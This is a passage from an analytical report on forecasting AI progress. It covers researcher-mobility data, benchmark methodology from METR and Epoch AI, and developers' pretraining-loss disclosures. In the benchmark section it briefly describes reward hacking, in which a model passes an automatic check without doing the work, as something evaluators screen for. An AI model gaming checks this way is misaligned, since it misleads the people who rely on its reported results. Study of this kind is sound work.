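| Author affiliations on papers | Employer and topic | About seven months from submission to a major conference, plus the time for analysis | People whose employers don't let them publish |
| Career profiles, such as LinkedIn's | Employer, job title, dates | Days to months, as the person chooses | Transfers within a company, profiles nobody updates |
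| Patents | Inventors, employer, invention | About 18 months from filing to publication | Methods that companies keep as trade secrets |
| American work-visa filings | Employer, job title and pay, without names | About a quarter | Citizens and permanent residents |
| Press reports | Famous people, sometimes their pay | Days | Everyone else |

Politics also affects visa filings. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). A fall in filings could therefore mean that companies wanted fewer researchers or that they couldn't hire them.

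Headcounts depend on who counts as an AI researcher. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) does not combine national workforce estimates into one ranking because their sources define AI jobs differently. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), the data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one. Among authors at the leading conference, the ratio is only 1.2 to one.

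### What the talent datasets count

The best-known talent data come from the author lists of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the think tank MacroPolo, records where a sample of authors from the 2022 meeting had studied and where they worked. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. MacroPolo called these authors roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers because NeurIPS accepts 20 to 25 per cent of submitted papers, but that rate applies to papers, not researchers.

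MacroPolo closed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) continues MacroPolo's series and covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the December 2025 meeting.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |

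These percentages are approximate. In March 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 random papers from the same 2025 meeting, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37 per cent of the authors were in China and 32 per cent in the United States, and that 51 per cent had a first degree from China. The two studies differ by two to six percentage points, about as much as the shares change in a year, so this series can show a trend over several years but not a sudden movement. The data also arrive late, since Carnegie published its results sixteen months after the papers were submitted in May 2025.

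The larger problem is that NeurIPS attracts some groups of researchers more than others. China now leads on the NeurIPS measure, yet the independent assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones in mid-2026. The Economist suggests that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. Rankings by reputation give a very different picture. According to TBPN Digest's *TBPN Metis List expands to 128 AI researchers* (2025), a technology talk show's list of influential researchers dropped citation counts because of this secrecy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employed 69 of the 128 people on it. Such a list depends on its compilers' judgement, but it covers the companies that matter most for early warning.

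Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, instead followed individuals, the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had come from China and worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had left for Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. By count alone, the loss to China was small, but a dataset that gives every researcher equal weight will miss the moves that matter most. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023 and whose Kimi models became some of the best that anyone can download.

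### Flyorov and the missing papers

An analyst can also watch for researchers who stop publishing. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. They reported the finding in an American journal and got no response. Two years later Flyorov searched foreign physics journals for work on nuclear fission. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) recounts that he found British, American and German physicists had published nothing on it for two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

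He was right about the British and the Americans, more than three years before Hiroshima. He was half right at best about Germany, since its project employed perhaps a thousand people and its leaders decided not to try for a bomb. American physicists also started to withhold fission papers in 1940, before the decision that the missing papers seemed to reveal. President Roosevelt agreed to explore a bomb only in October 1941. At first, then, the missing papers showed that the people who understood the subject thought it dangerous.

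Stalin signed the directive to investigate a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, five months after the letter, so he did not act on it as promptly as popular accounts say. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, links the directive to intelligence about German work. Moscow had obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in October 1941 but had done nothing with it. German troops were then advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Soviet scientists may still have made a difference. Igor Golovin, who worked with the project's scientific director, later said that the lack of any American response to the 1940 paper had helped to convince them, according to JF Ptak Science Books. The same page offers an innocent explanation, which is that Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler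 the year before the paper.

### Can AI companies' silence be read the same way?

Flyorov could infer a secret bomb programme from the absence of fission papers because they had stopped abruptly while physicists kept publishing on other subjects. The leading AI companies have withheld most details of how they train their best models since about 2023, through periods of both fast and slow progress. Silence that is equally common before jumps in capability and before slow periods has a likelihood ratio of one, so it doesn't help predict a jump.

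The companies still publish research. Google was the leading institution at NeurIPS in 2022, and in 2025 it came second among authors' affiliations, behind Tsinghua University, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The lower rank doesn't prove that Google published less, because the conference has grown from 1,428 papers in 2019 to 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. A company that published 100 papers there in each of those years would have had its share fall from 7.0 to 3.7 to 1.7 per cent. OpenAI still publishes contributors' names even where it withholds methods. The document it released with o1 lists 265 authors, and its credits for GPT-5 list 483 contributors, including marketing and design staff.

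In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying generative AI papers by six months if it considered them strategically important. By the time such a paper appears, the work it describes may already be in a released model.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to use publication data for early warning, and a narrower version of that idea might still work. An analyst would follow small groups who have published steadily on one technique, instead of a company's total output. If six people who wrote about the same way of training models all stopped publishing within a few months, while their colleagues continued, the analyst would have evidence close to Flyorov's. Researchers also stop publishing when they become managers, change fields or get bored, so someone would first have to measure how often such groups stop for these ordinary reasons.

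### Meta's hiring campaign of 2025

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models to a disappointing reception. On 30 June its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named the researchers he had hired for it from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who would lead it, came from Scale AI, a supplier of training data in which Meta had just bought a 49 per cent stake for about $14 billion. Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, became chief scientist in July. According to press reports of a leaked staff list, about 40 per cent of the division's 44 members had come from OpenAI and 20 per cent from Google DeepMind. The Economist notes that the list described half of them as being from China.

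The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, nine months after the announcement. Independent testers ranked it far above Llama 4 but behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Muse Wonder, which Meta called its first frontier model, followed in the third quarter of 2026, twelve to fifteen months after the hires.

An analyst who predicted in July 2025 that Meta would be competing near the front again within about a year would have been right, but one who predicted a capability jump would have been wrong, because Meta did not push the best available models beyond their previous trend. Companies mostly hire heavily from rivals when they have fallen behind, so a wave of such hiring is better evidence that a company will catch up than that it will lead. It is also unclear how much the hires contributed, because by the end of 2025 the division had the use of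 about a million H100 equivalents, and a weaker team with that much compute might have caught up too.

Outsiders could learn even less from departures about the companies that lost people. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, weeks after several of its researchers had left for Meta, and some of Meta's recruits returned to OpenAI that summer.

### DeepSeek's authors

A team that grows up inside one country, and mostly inside one company, produces few moves to observe. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the 223 people whom the Chinese developer DeepSeek credited in five papers between January 2024 and its R1 release a year later. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of publications, to trace each person's past institutions and found a record for 201 of them:

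- 111 people, or 55 per cent, had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions.
- 49 had belonged to an American institution at some point, 31 of them for a single year.
- 171 were at Chinese institutions in 2025, and 15 at American ones.

The study counters the idea that DeepSeek relied on untested beginners. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on OpenAI's o1 document. DeepSeek's median h-index, which depends on having several cited papers rather than one famous one, was slightly higher (7 against 6).

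Some of the career histories look wrong. The American institutions in the study include a children's hospital, several drug companies and a charity for infants, which suggests that OpenAlex sometimes merged different people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston also list Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although his public biographies place his education and career in China. Such errors give people foreign affiliations they never had, so the true share of home-grown researchers is probably higher than 55 per cent. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China.

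In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by Johnston and Zegart that covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before. The share of authors without a known affiliation rose from 10 to 24 per cent. Many of the newcomers may have published too little for their affiliations to be traced, and outside analysts would find these people the hardest to follow.

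Before R1, an analyst could have seen from the same data that DeepSeek was expanding, but could have learned little about what it would achieve. The number of authors on its main model papers rose from 86 in January 2024 to 156 in May, mostly because the May paper counted business, compliance, annotation and design staff as authors. The January paper named 53 such staff but didn't count them. If they are included, the total grew from 139 to 156. The number of research and engineering authors is a better guide, and it rose from 86 in January to 105 in May and 148 in December.

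The content of the papers was more useful than the author counts. All four core contributors to DeepSeek's June 2024 paper on a programming model later became core contributors to R1. One of them, Zhihong Shao, had led a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, which the study leaves out. That paper introduced the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, released eleven months later. It was free to read, but only a specialist would have recognised its importance.

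### Hidden moves, delayed moves and famous names

In these cases, a move by a known person gave nine to fifteen months of warning. It reliably indicated which company would improve, but it indicated which skill would improve only when the person was a specialist, as Brown was. It gave almost no indication of the size of the gain.

Lead times vary between countries because employment law differs. California voids nearly all non-compete clauses, so a researcher there can move to a rival developer immediately. Britain enforces reasonable clauses, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff on full pay for up to a year. Chinese law allows clauses of up to two years. Where such a clause applies, the public may learn of a move long before the person starts work, which gives a longer warning. But the delay also weakens the signal, because the compute needed for a given capability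 may fall three- to sixfold in a year, and a researcher who has not worked during that year brings older methods.

A company can easily hide a team if it already employs the people it needs. If Google moved forty engineers from its search business to a secret training project, their employer, visas and probably public profiles would stay the same. Developers also have reason to leave names off papers, since a published author list helps rivals decide whom to recruit.

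Hiring researchers just to appear strong is expensive. Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million, which few companies would pay for publicity alone. Advisory and part-time posts cost much less, and they make it harder to count an organisation's researchers even when nobody intends to deceive. Kaiming He, whose 2015 work on image recognition underlies much of modern AI, is a professor at MIT and a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind, according to ifeng (凤凰网). An analyst could count him at either organisation or both.

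### Headcount when AI does more of the research

AI systems already do a growing share of the research inside the leading developers, which makes the number of employees a poorer measure of how much research a company can do. Tadepalli's equation from the section on computing power raises research labour, human and AI together, to the power of 0.55. Suppose two developers have the same compute, but one has 1,500 researchers without AI assistance and the other has 500 whose AI systems multiply their output by four. An analyst who counts only people would expect the larger company to progress 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55). But the smaller company has a third more labour, equivalent to 2,000 researchers, and would progress about 1.2 times as fast as the larger one. The smaller company would be faster with any positive exponent.

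Individual moves may keep their value for longer, because an AI system can run experiments quickly but benefits greatly from someone who already knows which one will succeed. A researcher who changes employers could describe a method on the first day and have hundreds of AI agents test it by the end of the week. The move would then matter more than it does today, but it would give less warning than the nine months Meta's new division took to produce its first model.

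## Public benchmarks: what they measure and when they arrive

A benchmark score measures what a finished model can do, whereas chips, money and staff indicate who could build a better one. Outsiders can usually run the tests only after release, so a score has almost no lead time for the model it describes. However, the best scores have risen fairly steadily for years, so forecasters can extend the trend to models that do not exist yet.

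### How a score is produced, and how soon

The simplest benchmarks are lists of questions. A program sends each question to the model, compares the answer with a key and reports the share of correct answers. Tests of longer work also need a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, read files and see the results. Changing this software can change the score. When METR (2026) ran the same tasks in a new framework, its estimate of the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Both changes were within the margins of error.

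*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a model. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold. They then run it six times on every task in the main set, and several people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes the automatic check without doing the work. The runs could finish in a day if nothing broke, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

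Comparing METR's log of updates with the release dates listed by Epoch AI shows how long outsiders waited. For thirteen models released in 2025, the median wait was 11 days. These eight show the range:

| Model | Released | METR's score published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
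| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |

METR can publish on the day of release if the developer lets it test the model beforehand, as OpenAI did with o3. METR was replacing its tasks and software in January 2026, which may explain the two longest waits. Some models never get a score. In May 2026 METR's list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record. Epoch AI can be faster because it combines scores from many sources. It had rated Claude Fable 5.2 within two days of its release on 9 November 2026.

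### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years, so Epoch AI combines dozens of them into one scale. It uses the S-shaped formula from the section on computing power, which predicts a score from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI can estimate all three from the scores because some models took more than one test. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results link A to C. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

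The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from too hard to too easy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual data. A model needs to gain about 13 points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. At the recent pace of roughly 17 points a year, the best models cross that range in nine months on ARC-AGI and in two years on WeirdML. A government that tracked only ARC-AGI would therefore see a sudden jump in scores even if capability rose steadily.

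Until November 2026 Epoch AI chose the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. It now uses a Bayesian model, which starts with a very wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty and narrows it as scores come in. The result for each model is a range with probabilities attached, and the published index is its average. Each benchmark also has its own noise level, σ_b, which the model learns from the data:

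typical deviation = 2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score. If σ_b is 0.1, a model with an expected score of 50 per cent will typically score within 10 points of that, and a model with an expected score of 90 per cent will typically score within 6. Epoch AI rates a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

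Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, writes that the change was made to justify uncertainty estimates better and to compare models directly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. Epoch AI can now also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, which an official needs when deciding whether a new model is really better. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

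One weakness of the new method affects the strongest models most. The formula assigns infinite capability to a perfect score, so Epoch AI replaces 100 per cent with 99.9 per cent. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9 per cent puts a model's capability 69 points above the test's difficulty, while a score of 99 per cent puts it only 46 points above. The replacement value is arbitrary, and Tim H (2026) found that it affects the results in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

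A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures ability in hours of human work. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

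chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon at 137 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 an 89 per cent chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

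A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an experienced employee would.

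The estimates depend on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in the human task times, which METR treats as exact, affect the results. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the level. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so a law that took effect at a horizon of, say, 40 hours could be triggered about five months too early or too late.

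Fithian (2026) also questions the growth rate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assumes that a tenfold increase in human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption, refitted the data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so part of the acceleration in METR's measure during those years may be an artefact of the assumption.

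The suite is also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a new suite that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

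The two measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale explained 85 per cent of the variation in time horizons, and when Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Both measures rely heavily on coding and mathematics, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

### What a score confirms

A government can learn from a benchmark score which company's released model has a skill, and roughly how strong the skill is. The score comes too late to warn about that model, but it can warn about others. In October 2026 *The Epoch Brief* reported that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. A high cybersecurity score for a closed model therefore gives roughly half a year's warning that the skill will become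 available to everyone, including people whom a closed developer would refuse to serve. Weeks later Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, in a sealed test environment.

### How well trends have predicted the next models

Forecasting from a trend requires choosing a curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and measured how well each predicted the following six months. On the capabilities index, the time horizon and a mathematics index, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, but they imply very different forecasts.

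| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | 80% time horizon of about 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August |
| Case for very fast progress, early 2025 | 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 (range 15–40) | About 12 hours by February (interval 5.3–66) |
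| Betting market, March 2026 | Top capabilities index score for 2026 most likely 170–175 | 174 in November |

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a widely read scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) compared it with GPT-5's results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by August. He concluded that progress in 2025 was instead about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, with the horizon doubling every 135 days rather than every 210.

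The 2026 error was an underestimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and that she forecast 24 in case growth had accelerated. Five weeks after she published the forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The forecast depended heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours, a doubling time of 196 days gives 20 hours by the end of 2026, while 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024, gives about 110. The suite METR used at the time could not have shown which was right, because both figures are above its 16-hour limit.

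The capabilities index has been easier to predict. In a March 2026 copy of Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders gave 170–175 a 29 per cent chance, more than any other range, and Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 174. The record rose from 127.3 in April 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or 16.6 points a year. Extending that line to November 2026 gives 170, which is less than three months of progress below the actual score. Using the pace from before the 2024 acceleration would have given about 162, eight months behind.

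Such a forecast has a lead time of about a year, which no other public source of information about ability offers. It predicts the level of the best model but not which company will build it, and Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about four months of progress of one another. Owen's tests showed that the errors are larger for particular skills. A trend also cannot predict a capability jump, which is by definition a departure from the trend, but it can help people recognise one.

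### How long the acceleration of 2024 went unnoticed

Epoch AI dates an acceleration in the capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Governments learned of both much later.

| | Capabilities index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the acceleration | April 2024 | October 2024 |
| First suspected in print | March 2025, from METR's data (11 months) | March 2025 (5 months) |
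| Confirmed | Late December 2025 (20 months) | January 2026 (15 months) |
| Confirmed by testing curves on later data | April 2026 (24 months) | April 2026 (18 months) |

METR's March 2025 paper introducing time horizons reported a doubling time of seven months and noted that growth since 2024 looked faster, though this was based on very few models. Epoch AI's index appeared in autumn 2025, and Ho and colleagues still fitted a single straight line to their data. In January 2026, results from METR's larger task suite supported the faster rate.

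Some of the delay was unavoidable, because a single high score can be luck. On Epoch AI's index, the old pace would have taken the record to about 131 by September 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.2 that month, with an interval from 129.7 to 139.7, so it could still have been on the old trend. In December 2024 the old pace would have given 133, and the full version of o1 scored 142.3, with a lower bound of 139.9. Anyone keeping the index at the time could therefore have seen a clear break after about eight months. The other twelve months passed because nobody was yet keeping such an index or checking each new record against the old trend.

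The industry's best score can also hide changes at individual companies. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the records by developer and argued that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their old rate until late 2025, then began rising roughly twice as fast. On this reading, the acceleration at Anthropic that some people attribute to AI systems doing research may instead be a delayed version of the gains OpenAI got from reinforcement learning a year earlier. Data since Anthropic's acceleration are sparse, and both explanations could be partly right. Either way, a separate trend line for each developer would have shown the change sooner.

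### Where scores mislead

As the first section explained, benchmarks saturate, and their measurements then become less precise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is too wide to distinguish a model that can do an afternoon's work from one that can do more than a week's. Combining tests helps only as long as someone keeps writing harder ones. Ho and colleagues think their scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them.

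Test questions can also leak into training data. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this in 2024 by writing more than a thousand new problems to match those in GSM8K, a popular public test of school arithmetic. Several families of models did consistently worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones, while the leading models showed little difference. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, open-weight models are further behind closed ones than their scores suggest, and the half-year warning described above is an underestimate.

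Leaderboards can also overrate new models. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's published entry was also a version tuned for conversation, and the Llama 4 that people could download ranked far lower. The site's operators disputed the size of the effect. Votes cast after release do correct such errors over time, but the first weeks matter most for early warning.

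The most serious problem is that models with high scores do not always do well at real work. On 17 November 2026 Epoch AI published a test in which its staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. In October *The Epoch Brief* had described 11 such tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the institute's work. METR found a similar weakness with its new suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

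Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated time horizons from capabilities index scores and compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress. Some of the gap must come from differences in how the companies chose tasks and defined success, and from converting one scale into another. But its direction fits the strengths of reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that a program can mark, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Epoch AI's WeirdML index, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration, though its data go back only about a year before reasoning models.

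Better test design removes some of these problems. METR keeps its tasks private and uses only providers that do not store them. Epoch AI runs many tests itself, so developers cannot choose which of those results to publish. However, a developer may have seen a private test's questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them, so Epoch AI held back a separate set. Audits can find badly written tests, and they suggest there are many. Of eight benchmarks in Epoch AI's October 2026 reviews, one passed, three were flawed and four provided too little information for a verdict. None of these measures prevents saturation, and keeping automatically graded questions secret does not make them more like real work. Hand-graded tasks are more like real work, but they need experts' time for every new model.

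## Measurements taken inside the developers before release

Developers can benchmark a new model months before the public can, so only outsiders get the scores late. Developers also have figures that nobody else can produce, such as a model's loss at the end of pretraining and the share of their own research that AI systems do. OpenAI and Anthropic kept most of these figures secret until the autumn of 2026. Then, within about a month, each published a record of its models' losses, and METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data.

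### How long models stay inside

No developer publishes a full list of when it finished its models and when it began to use them. The gap before release has to be estimated from scattered dates:

| Model | Early sign of it | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announced its scores on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | almost 4 months |
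| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview, which has the same pretraining loss, in April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 2 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI posted mathematical proofs by an unreleased model, possibly a close relative, on 6 October 2026 | mid-November 2026 | about 6 weeks |

The gaps shrink down the table, but this is weak evidence that developers now release models faster, because the early signs differ in kind. The last two rows also involve some guessing. Two models with the same loss probably came from the same pretraining run, but Anthropic may have trained Fable 5 further between April and June. The o3 that OpenAI released was a different version from the one it tested in December.

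Anthropic's disclosure in December allows a more systematic estimate. The company scores its models on AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks added. According to 机器之心, the disclosure includes AECI scores for three models that the public has never been able to use. The last column converts the difference into time at 29 points a year, the recent trend that *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) took from a METR chart of the same index.

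| 2026 | Unreleased model | Best released Claude | Difference | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 | 2 weeks |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 | 8 weeks |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 | 12 weeks |

The September model still outscored every released Claude in early December, so its lead had already lasted more than two months. Two to four months seems a fair estimate of the typical gap for 2026, though a developer can choose to wait much longer, as with GPT-4, where the gap was seven months.

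The gap may widen. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Anthropic has also proposed a cooling-off period of some days between finishing a frontier model and using it for AI research.

### What pretraining loss measures

Loss is the earliest of the internal measurements, because a developer can calculate it before reinforcement learning starts. As the section on computing power explained, it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. In the sentence "I really like chocolate", which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses as an example, one of these is the probability that the model gives to "chocolate" after reading the first three words. Suppose a text has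 three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent:

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

This average is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss converts it back into a typical probability, here 46 per cent. On OpenAI's test text, taken from the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a typical probability of 37 per cent) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40 per cent). GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 (47 per cent).

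In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, tracks the source of most progress. He says the many techniques that developers apply to a model mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Loss is also a practical warning sign because it condenses general ability into one figure, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may reveal a stronger model before anyone has thought of a test for its new skills.

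### The curves of November and December 2026

On 22 November, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to Astra, and of an unreleased model. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. He wanted to persuade developers to adopt common limits on loss, which none would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They dated the models by release, so OpenAI's staff must have seen the first of the lower losses earlier, perhaps in late 2025. Outsiders learned of the acceleration nine months after the first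 of the lower-loss models went on sale.

OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 lower than Astra's. That gap is about ten weeks of progress at the new pace. Anthropic's November model had a similar lead of twelve weeks over the company's best public model.

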